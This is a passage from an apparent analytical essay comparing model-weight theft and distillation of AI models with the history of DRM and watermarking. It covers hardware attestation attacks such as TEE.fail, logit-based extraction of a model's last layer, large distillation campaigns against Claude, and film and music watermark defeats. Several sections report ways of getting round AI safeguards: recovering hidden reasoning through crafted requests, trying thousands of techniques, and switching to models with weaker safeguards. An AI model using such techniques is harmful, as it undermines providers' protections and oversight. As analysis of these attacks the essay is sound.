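In October 2025 researchers announced that they had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers. Their attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), required physical access to a server, control of its operating system, and a device that sits between the processor and the memory and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

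The researchers could use an extracted key to sign false reports for any computer. They also presented a report from an Nvidia GPU in another machine as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no protection. A developer who relied on these reports alone would have sent the key for its weights to an unprotected computer.

The attack works because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values and eventually infer a secret. Intel's earlier memory encryption for PCs produced a different result with each write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up this variation when it extended the protection to as much as a terabyte, the scale that large models need. Intel has indicated that it can't fix this in existing processors with an update.

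Two related attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device on the memory connection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that they worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in current servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same repetitive encryption, although Battering RAM exploits it by making two addresses lead to one place in memory.

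The chipmakers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel's protection does not cover physical attacks of this type, and for the same reason AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures. Both companies expect data centre operators to provide physical security. That is reasonable for a bank that fears hackers and trusts its cloud provider's guards, but it doesn't help a developer who fears the operator. The Xbox One's designers had planned for a hostile owner more than a decade earlier.

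Physical security also doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The chip derives its signing keys from this secret. The result concerns one generation of processors, but a locked cage and a camera would not prevent the attack.

### One copy is enough

The Xbox One's protection lasted twelve years, but that is less encouraging for model weights than it seems. Hackers have to repeat the Bliss attack on each console, whereas every machine running a given model holds the same weights, so one extraction is enough and only the first-break cost *F* matters.

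A game decrypted on one Xbox still needs a console or an emulator to run, but stolen weights run on GPUs that anyone with enough money can buy or rent.

The number of sites therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each site has a probability *p* of leaking the weights while they are still valuable, and leaks at different sites are independent. With *N* sites, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

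| Sites holding the weights | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 10,000 | almost certain | almost certain |

These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a developer could reasonably install a model at five sites and not in a popular phone app. At the lower value of *p*, going from 20 sites to 200 raises the risk as much as making each of the 20 sites ten times less secure. A newly published attack can also raise *p* at every site on the same day.

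### Guards, inspections and contracts

Having only a few sites makes it practical to watch them. A technician who wanted to use TEE.fail at a customer's site would have to reach the server, fit the device and take control of the operating system, probably without explaining why the machine had gone offline. Cameras, tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections could expose the attempt. The $1,000 is therefore too low an estimate of *F* in a guarded building, where most of the cost is in getting access and avoiding detection.

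After TEE.fail, some services that rely on confidential computing began checking where a machine is, and some began letting users approve individual processors. These checks greatly reduce the value of a stolen signing key. If a developer accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to request the weights. If the developer accepts only 50 listed processors, the attacker needs access to one of those 50.

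Contracts help too. A developer can demand inspections, set penalties and refuse to supply its next model to a customer who breaks the rules. The developer can also put a forensic mark in each customer's weights. A large cloud company would probably lose far more business by stealing one model than it could gain from using it. Such threats work on companies, as they did on the sellers of DVD-copying software.

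All of this assumes that the people guarding the hardware aren't working for the thief. A foreign government could order a data centre operator to admit its engineers, and might let inspectors see only what it wanted them to see. Leading state groups could easily afford the equipment. The main deterrent would be the diplomatic and commercial damage from getting caught, and a state might accept that damage for a sufficiently capable model. The developer has more control over which model it installs abroad than over what happens to the model there.

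### Hiding the weights inside the hardware

Confidential computing also leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*. The GPU reads the weights constantly, and decrypting them each time would make it far too slow. The hardware instead controls which programs may read that memory, so someone who could probe the chips directly or get around the firmware might still recover the weights. Many services don't use confidential computing, partly because it adds 10% to 20% to response times, according to Jain and colleagues.

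Their own defence, CloakLM, makes stolen memory harder to interpret. AI software normally stores weights in orderly blocks, so a thief with a raw copy can tell where each layer of the model begins. CloakLM shuffles the weights, scatters them across the GPU's memory and restricts the traffic through which a thief could extract them. The legitimate program keeps a map so it can still find them. In tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Alibaba's Qwen models, the system ran at close to normal speed.

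Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which also fairly describes Denuvo. CloakLM assumes that the developer controls the server's software and that the attacker is someone else in the building, such as another customer of the same data centre or a technician with a probe. An attacker who takes over the operating system can read the map, so CloakLM offers little protection against a customer who owns and fully controls the server. ArrowMatch suggests that if the developer adapted its model from a public one, a thief might also be able to put the shuffled weights back in order by comparing them with the public model's.

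In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, a "secure weight module": a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would accept questions and return answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights and no general-purpose operating system for an attacker to take over. The weights would be stored in their own memory, which the factory or developer could write to only once, and a separate circuit would detect forbidden operations. The device would erase its secrets if somebody tried to open it.

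A secure weight module would resemble the Xbox One's security processor, but that processor handled keys and small programs, while the module would have to contain the equivalent of a whole GPU and run nearly as fast as an ordinary one. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. They report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against the most capable states, and they think the complete module is probably several years away.

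A finished module would greatly increase *F*, but a thief would still need to open only one. The module also would not prevent distillation from the model's answers, which Gekker and colleagues list as an open problem.

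## Can a model be copied through its outputs alone?

A sealed module that never revealed its weights would still have to output answers. Film companies face the same problem, known as the analog hole. However well they encrypt a film, the screen has to show a picture, and a customer can record it with a camera.

Pirates label their copies by how they made them. A "cam" is a recording of a cinema screen, often including the audience's heads and coughs. A "telesync" also has sound recorded directly, for example from a socket for people with hearing aids. A "WEBRip" is a recording of a stream, compressed again with a small loss of detail, while a "WEB-DL" is the streaming service's own file with the encryption removed. People put up with cams mainly while a film is only in cinemas and lose interest once a better copy appears.

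Even a poor camcorder recording made in a cinema captures the whole film. A thousand recorded answers from a chatbot cover only the questions that were asked, and the next person will ask something else. To copy a model from its answers, someone has to train another model that can also answer questions that nobody asked the original.

### What the student learns

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student is usually a general language model that its owner has already trained on trillions of words from elsewhere. The owner sends the teacher questions and saves the answers, and training then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the student gives to the successive tokens of an answer, training tries to reduce

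*L* = −ln *q*₁ − ln *q*₂ − …

Suppose the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Then *L* is 3.2. Raising the second probability to 0.5 would lower *L* by 1.6, whereas raising the third to 1 would lower it by only 0.2. Training therefore changes the student most at the steps it would have got wrong. A bare answer to a maths problem has one or two such steps, but the written-out working may have hundreds, so copiers want the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

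A teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model that learns from such grades improves its own attempts, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, its reasoning model, DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work. It trained a much smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved only 47%.

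An earlier attempt at copying was less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated the copies about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the copies had mostly picked up its style and had hardly improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The two results are compatible, because competition maths is a narrow subject and DeepSeek's examples included the working. A distilled copy performs well on tasks that its examples cover thoroughly, but it may only imitate the original's style on others.

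Narrow models, such as embedding models, are easier to copy. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with other texts. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes small models that accurately mimic commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere and were cheap to train. One was trained on outputs from both companies' models at once, which has no equivalent in film piracy.

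### Recovering the weights themselves

A distilled model does similar work to the original model but has different weights. Recovering the original's weights from its answers is a separate problem, and researchers have solved only a small part of it.

A language model's last layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h* (32,000 tokens against 4,096 internal numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B), so the scores can't vary freely. In a model with three tokens and two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, the scores might be *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and the third would always be the sum of the other two. Somebody who collects enough lists of scores can use such regularities to work out *h* and then the layer's weights, apart from an unknown mixing of the internal numbers. HDCP, the encryption between players and screens, failed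 for a similar reason, because its keys were also linear combinations of one another.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension (*h*) of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described the same weakness and noted that customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

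The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version it is 0.4%.

The attack worked because providers let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and also showed them the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Carlini's group warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack needed. HDCP's designers could not make a similar change to players and screens that people already owned.

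Attackers have since succeeded with less information. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a small model's complete last layer, up to the same unknown mixing, using only the tokens the model chose. They also found that rounding errors leak more information about the scores, and described how a provider can suppress this leak. But a thief who wants a working model would still get much more from distillation.

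### 151 million exchanges

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's ability to reason, program and use other software. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, whose campaign was still running, redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

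The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

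| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies they describe and also campaigns for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic did explain how it identified the companies, for example by matching details of requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as their own models' work, so not every exchange became training data.

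Distillation on this scale is cheap compared with stealing weights. As an illustration, if Alibaba's average answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, 151 million answers would cost about $3.8 million. Uren reports that resellers in China charge 70% to 90% less than the official price, which would cut the cost to between $0.4 million and $1.1 million. By comparison, RAND assumed a budget of $10 million for one operation by a leading state group.

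### The agencies' warning

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI and thought that the Chinese government probably knew about it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the government knew.

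The agencies said DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates conflict. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't have contributed to the original R1, which made the company famous.

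The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. The omission is probably small if they meant what DeepSeek paid for the data, since five billion tokens at $25 per million would cost $125,000, but it is enormous if they meant what American companies had spent developing the teacher models.

None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. In response to an earlier suspicion, DeepSeek told reviewers at *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, although its base model had trained on web pages that included AI-written text.

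The Chinese government replied the next day. The foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Neither reply addressed the accusations about fake accounts.

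### How much of the progress is copied?

Anthropic claimed in February that its Chinese rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The effort that companies put into these campaigns supports this claim. So does an experiment by DeepSeek, in which a small model learned far more from R1's examples than from trial and error. Alibaba could have collected 800,000 examples from Claude in half a day. Anthropic also found in its own tests that fewer exchanges than these companies had harvested could greatly improve a model.

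However, a student model has to be good already. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would have been less than 0.1% of its training data. That percentage understates their influence, because the last stages of training, which shape how a model reasons and behaves, use much less data than the first. But DeepSeek still needed its own engineers and computers for most of the work.

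Another objection is that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, as China's commerce ministry argued in an earlier statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The agencies claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, and American export controls made it unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one. The ministry's argument is weaker for earlier versions of Claude, which Moonshot had been querying for at least a year, according to the agencies.

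Open-weight models lag American companies' models by longer in hacking than in general ability. This is some indirect evidence that they learn much from those models' outputs, because American developers restrict what their models will answer about hacking. The difference could also arise because American companies put more effort into hacking skills, or test them earlier.

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published a direct test, which would mean training the same large model with and without the harvested exchanges. Distillation probably explains much of how quickly Chinese companies have matched American models' reasoning and programming, but much less of how they built the underlying models. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses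 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Closing the accounts

Providers' first defence is to refuse service to suspected copiers. Pay-TV operators had to do the same against card sharing, in which one genuine subscriber's card served many viewers. The AI equivalent of card sharing is the "transfer station", a reseller that sends many people's requests through accounts in other countries. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

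Identity checks have limited effect because people sell ways around them. Uren describes suppliers of foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and agents who travel to poor countries to recruit real people for checks in person. Students, programmers and hobbyists who want to use Claude pay for much of this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

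Rate limits are even weaker. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. An ordinary programmer's AI agent could make that many. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or five to six per account per day. Customers would not tolerate a limit low enough to stop that. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as the same narrow task arriving in thousands of variations. The agencies also want providers to share what they find, since a copier blocked by one service can switch automatically to another.

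Lawsuits over copy protection worked best against companies with something to lose, and Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York, is one. But Uren notes that the US government dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

### Hidden reasoning and spoiled answers

A provider can also withhold the most useful part of the output, much as an online game keeps part of its software on a server. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, along with a coded reference that it can use later to retrieve the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could start a new session and get Claude to turn the reference back into the reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since restricted how new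 accounts can edit the conversation that comes before the hidden reasoning. Fixes like this take effect for everyone at once, but hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking it.

The agencies recommend secretly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. SecureWorld's examples include shallower reasoning, changes of style, and different but still correct ways of solving a problem. The closest precedent is the game *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, which quietly spoiled cracked copies of itself. Crackers eventually learned to test their work by playing the game, and the agencies report that Chinese companies similarly test the quality of their harvested answers. *Spyro* could detect an altered program, but an AI provider has to guess from behaviour who is copying, and a wrong guess gives a paying customer worse answers without explanation.

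Refusing to answer has worked better in at least one case. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to harvest hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. Such safeguards protect a skill only if every provider with a comparable model has them.

### Marks that survive training

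If a teacher model's text is watermarked, a student trained on that text may reproduce the watermark. A typical text watermark makes the model slightly favour certain tokens, and the student learns this preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) shows that such training can be detected with high confidence when only 5% of the student's training text is watermarked. This requires access to the student's weights, which many of the Chinese companies publish.

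However, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that copiers can remove the mark by rewording the teacher's answers before training or by cancelling the learned preference afterwards. The student lost little of what it had learned when the preference was cancelled. Even a mark that survives, like a forensic mark on a leaked film, identifies the source of the copy but does not stop anyone from using it.

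### A camera the owner can see

The analog hole exists for AI models too, because an answer good enough to help a customer is also good enough to train on. But an AI provider receives every request and can close the account that sent it or change the model the same day, whereas a film studio cannot see someone recording a film at home. The copier also has to start again with each new model, while a film pirate needs to record a film only once.

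This advantage disappears when copiers buy answers second-hand. SenseTime, another Chinese company that Anthropic named, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other apps and routing services. Those people were asking questions for their own purposes, so their requests would not look like distillation. When a company such as Moonshot publishes its model's weights, anyone can download whatever the model learned from Claude without sending Anthropic any requests.

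## How did watermarks on music and film fare?

A film studio can't stop someone from recording a screen, but it can hide a signal in the picture or sound, and the recording will pick up that signal too. In the mid-1990s, film and record companies hoped such watermarks would make up for the analog hole.

How easily a watermark fails depends a great deal on who reads it. A music or video player can check for the mark and refuse to play copies. An owner can put a forensic mark in every copy and read it privately after a leak. Or the owner can let everyone read the mark, so that anyone who finds a picture or recording can learn its source. Companies tried all three and had the most success with private reading.

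### Three weeks to break SDMI

In 2000 the record companies wanted portable music players to reject illegally downloaded songs. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of more than 200 companies and organisations, was choosing a watermark for this purpose. It apparently planned to put two signals in each song. A robust signal would survive compression and show that the song was protected, while a fragile one would break if someone compressed the song, as people usually did before sharing it. A player that detected only the robust signal would reject the song.

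SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, issued a challenge in an open letter that Information Security News quoted: "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them." The letter, which BetaNews' *Help Wanted* (2000) reprinted, offered prizes of up to $10,000. Contestants had about three weeks, from 15 September to 8 October, to attack six technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark. Contestants had to make the second song's mark undetectable without spoiling the sound, and could check on a website whether they had succeeded.

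A team that included Edward Felten, the Princeton critic of DRM, defeated all four watermarks. Craver, McGregor and colleagues explain in *Reading Between the Lines* that comparing the two versions of the same song often revealed how a mark worked. One mark consisted of faint echoes whose delays changed 50 times a second, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps. The team recognised the method and then found it described in a patent owned by Verance, a watermarking company. Another mark relied on short bursts of sound near a single pitch, so it failed if the song's pitch changed slightly.

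After judging 447 submissions, however, SDMI found successful attacks on only two of the six technologies and could not repeat one of those attacks on other songs, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). But contestants had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect a prize. Craver and colleagues refused so that they could publish, and they understood that SDMI then stopped counting them as entrants.

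There was also a dispute about sound quality. SDMI used expert listeners, or "golden ears", to judge the altered songs, and the attacks on one of the four marks passed their test. For the other three, the researchers' only evidence was that SDMI's website had accepted their files. The researchers' result is still the better guide to what pirates could have done, because pirates would have had more than three weeks and a real player to study, and people who downloaded free music already tolerated some loss of quality. Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, also quotes a second team that defeated all four watermarks.

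Felten's team planned to present its paper at a workshop in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the RIAA, the record companies' trade body, wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf. In the letter, reproduced in *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack* (2001), Oppenheim asked him to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. Verance's watermark was already in use on DVD-Audio discs, and Oppenheim warned that publication "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA". The team withdrew its talk, but somebody had already posted the letter and the paper online.

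In June the researchers asked a court to confirm their right to publish. RIAA and SDMI (2001) replied that they had repeatedly said they did not intend to sue, which is hard to reconcile with Oppenheim's letter. The team presented the paper that August, and the court dismissed the case in November. The threat delayed the official presentation by about four months but did not delay the leaked paper. It may also have kept other work secret. EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* lists a statement from the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson, who had found severe flaws in HDCP but would not publish them because he sometimes travelled to the United States.

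SDMI suspended its work in May 2001 without having agreed on a watermark for players.

### Cinavia and the players that didn't look for it

Verance did better with Cinavia, a watermark for film soundtracks released in 2010. Blu-ray players with a Cinavia detector check for two kinds of mark. The first is in soundtracks made for cinemas, so a home player that finds it must be playing a pirated recording, and it stops playback. The second is in soundtracks sold on Blu-ray. If a player finds this mark but the film no longer has its AACS encryption, somebody has copied the film, and the player mutes the sound.

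*Cinavia DRM* (Ganesh T S, 2012) tested Cinavia on a PlayStation 3. A clip of *The Wolfman*, apparently recorded in a cinema with a microphone, stopped within seconds despite very noisy sound. Two copies of Blu-ray films with recompressed soundtracks also triggered the detector, one within a minute and the other after more than 20 minutes.

Cinavia survived this treatment partly because it carried only about three bits of information every 15 seconds. Digital film sound typically has 48,000 samples a second, so each bit was spread over 240,000 samples, and noise could hide a bit only by disturbing a great many of them. *Copyright and DRM* compares watermarks to radio signals that resist jamming, which also have to send information slowly.

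No public tool removed Cinavia's watermark until August 2013, about three years after its release. That tool cut the marked parts out of the soundtrack and left audible gaps. Other people reported that they could hide the watermark by lowering the pitch, but the change was large enough for listeners to notice. Users later suspected that a commercial "removal" product replaced the marked soundtrack with an unmarked one from another edition of the film.

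The mark was hard to remove, but most pirates didn't need any of these methods, because the only players that had to look for it were licensed Blu-ray models that manufacturers submitted for approval after 1 February 2012. The free program VLC had no detector, and neither did media players that ordinary shops sold for $40. In the earlier inequality, Cinavia therefore added at most about $40 to a viewer's repeat cost *c*, and the viewer paid it only once to watch any number of pirated films.

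Ganesh T S concluded that Cinavia worked against only one rare kind of piracy, in which someone unknowingly bought a counterfeit disc. He probably underrated Cinavia slightly, since some people who wanted to watch a downloaded film on the player under their television would not have bothered to buy another player. Studios paid only four cents a disc and $50 for each soundtrack, so a studio that sold a million discs paid about $40,000. If it earned, say, $10 on each disc, 4,000 extra sales would have covered the cost. Player manufacturers paid between $10,000 and $300,000 a year and had less to gain. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) still has terms for studios that use Verance's mark.

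The same method has worked better for banknotes. Euro notes contain a mark from Digimarc, and programs such as Photoshop block images that contain it. Software companies lose almost nothing by including the detector because few customers want to copy money, whereas many customers wanted a media player that would play anything.

### What a detector gives away

A player that blocks marked copies has to contain a watermark detector, so anyone who buys the player can use it to check whether altered copies are still blocked. This is a form of the trusted-client problem.

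Suppose a mark is a secret pattern of *n* plus and minus signs. The detector scores a recording against the pattern and reports a mark if the score is above some threshold. If a recording's score is very close to the threshold, a tiny change to one part of the sound may change the detector's answer, depending on the sign for that part. Each answer can therefore reveal about one sign. If *n* is 1,000, the attacker needs roughly 1,000 answers, whereas someone guessing the whole pattern at once would face 2^*n* possibilities, a number with 302 digits. Hackers gained a similar advantage over the Xbox 360 when they guessed its secret value one byte at a time.

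Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk of Philips analysed this "sensitivity attack" in 1998. A detector that responds slowly or unpredictably makes the attack harder. If each result took 20 minutes, as in the slowest of the PlayStation tests, 1,000 results would take two weeks. But Cinavia detectors were also in software players for PCs, where an attacker could examine the code.

A detector helps even an attacker who learns nothing about the watermark's pattern, because it shows when the mark is gone. The attacker can then stop before damaging the sound any further.

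### Marks that anyone can read

An owner who wants the public to read a mark has to give everyone a detector, including people who want to remove the mark. From 1996 Photoshop included software that read Digimarc's marks in pictures. Digimarc also searched the web for marked pictures and reported them to their owners. One way to defeat the search was to cut a picture into small pieces that a web page displayed side by side. Viewers saw the whole picture, but each piece was too small for the detector to find the mark.

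The schemes were also fragile. Ross Anderson's students wrote a program called StirMark that stretched and shifted an image very slightly, about as much as printing and rescanning it would. According to *Copyright and DRM*, it defeated almost every marking scheme that existed at the time. Anderson adds that someone with a detector could remove the owner's mark and insert their own, which would make the picture appear to come from someone else.

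Public marks were less useful than their inventors expected. Many hoped owners would use them to prove ownership in court, but lawyers could already do that with contracts. Most pictures had never been marked, so a viewer could learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

Recognition software took over much of the job of watermarks on music and video. YouTube's Content ID compares each upload with a database of works that owners have registered. It adds no mark that a pirate could remove, so a pirate has to change the work enough that the software no longer recognises it. It can't recognise unregistered works.

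### Whose copy leaked?

Forensic marks were better suited to the film industry's leaks, because so many came from insiders and a studio could list everyone it had sent a film to before release.

These people included the members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who choose the Oscar winners. Studios send them copies of new films, called screeners. For the 2004 awards, members had to promise in writing not to share their screeners, and studios marked each tape individually. When copies appeared online that January, the marks identified the source as Carmine Caridi, an actor who had been sending his screeners to a man in Illinois, who copied them. The FBI arrested the man, the Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered Caridi to pay Warner Bros. $300,000.

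The marks identified the source within weeks, but the leaked films could not be recalled, and later screeners still leaked. In December 2015, a screener of *The Hateful Eight* appeared online days before the film's release. Investigators traced it to a copy sent to the producer Andrew Kosove, who said he had never seen the disc. A forensic mark can show whose copy leaked, but identifying the person who leaked it requires other evidence. The number of leaks the marks prevented is also hard to estimate, because nobody hears about a screener that a member decided not to lend.

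A related method, traitor tracing, identifies the player or account whose keys were used to make a pirated copy. Blu-ray's AACS system can include several versions of some scenes on a disc, and each player's keys open only one version of each. The versions in a pirated copy are therefore evidence of which player decrypted it. Ganesh T S notes that investigators need pirated copies of several discs from the same player. He writes that the industry seldom withdrew keys, because a whole product line might share them.

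### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the marks differ. Trappe, Wu and Liu describe how colluders can average or combine several copies to disrupt the marks. Simple serial numbers are especially weak. If one copy contains 0110 and another 0101, the colluders can see that the last two digits differ and mix the copies to produce 0111, which may be an innocent person's number.

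*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) introduced a much better way to choose the numbers. For each position in the code, the owner secretly picks a probability *p*, and each recipient gets a 1 there with probability *p* and otherwise a 0. When a pirated copy turns up, the owner scores each recipient at the positions where the copy has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.

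For example, if *p* is 0.1, a match gains 3 points and a mismatch loses one third of a point. An innocent person's average score at that position is

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.

An innocent person's total therefore stays near zero, and over *m* positions it typically strays by about √*m*. The colluders can't all stay near zero, because every digit in the pirated copy came from at least one of them. Tardos showed that their combined score grows in proportion to *m* however they mix their copies, so at least one of *c* colluders must score around *m*/*c*. To accuse that person safely, *m*/*c* has to exceed the highest score that any of *n* innocent people is likely to reach by chance, which is around √(*m* log(*n*/*ε*)), where *ε* is the acceptable chance of a false accusation. Solving for *m* gives a code length proportional to

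*c*² log(*n*/*ε*).

Tardos's original proof multiplied this by 100, using natural logarithms. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, cut the length by a factor of about four, so 25 is a reasonable multiplier for an example. With 6,000 recipients and a 0.1% chance of accusing an innocent person, log(*n*/*ε*) is log(6,000,000), or about 15.6. The last column below assumes the owner can hide one digit per second, so a two-hour film holds 7,200.

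| Colluders to resist | Digits needed | Two-hour films needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 × 5² × 15.6 = 9,750 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 × 10² × 15.6 = 39,000 | 6 |

Resisting ten colluders instead of five takes four times as many digits, and the owner may have to wait for the same group to leak six films before it can accuse anyone. Adding recipients lengthens the code much less. With 6 million recipients instead of 6,000, resisting five colluders would take about 14,000 digits, only 44% more. Tardos also proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor, so the length must grow with *c*², the square of the number of colluders, however the code is designed.

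The colluders need only five more copies. If the copies came from Academy members, ten people would have to risk expulsion, and each would have to trust the other nine to keep quiet. But on a streaming service that charges $15 a month, one pirate could open ten accounts under false names for $150.

### Who can check that the mark has gone?

Forensic marks held up best, largely because the owner never has to give anyone the detector. A leaker who alters a film to hide its mark can't test whether the change worked, and so must either damage the picture more than necessary or risk being caught. SDMI's contestants, by contrast, could use a website to check whether their attacks had worked.

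Colour printers are a good example of this secrecy. In the 1980s Xerox and Canon began making their machines print a code of tiny, barely visible yellow dots that identified the machine and helped investigators trace forged money. The public did not learn of the code until a Dutch court case in 2004. Volunteers then worked out how to read it, and software that removes it is now available. The code stayed secret for about two decades mainly because outsiders did not know to look for it.

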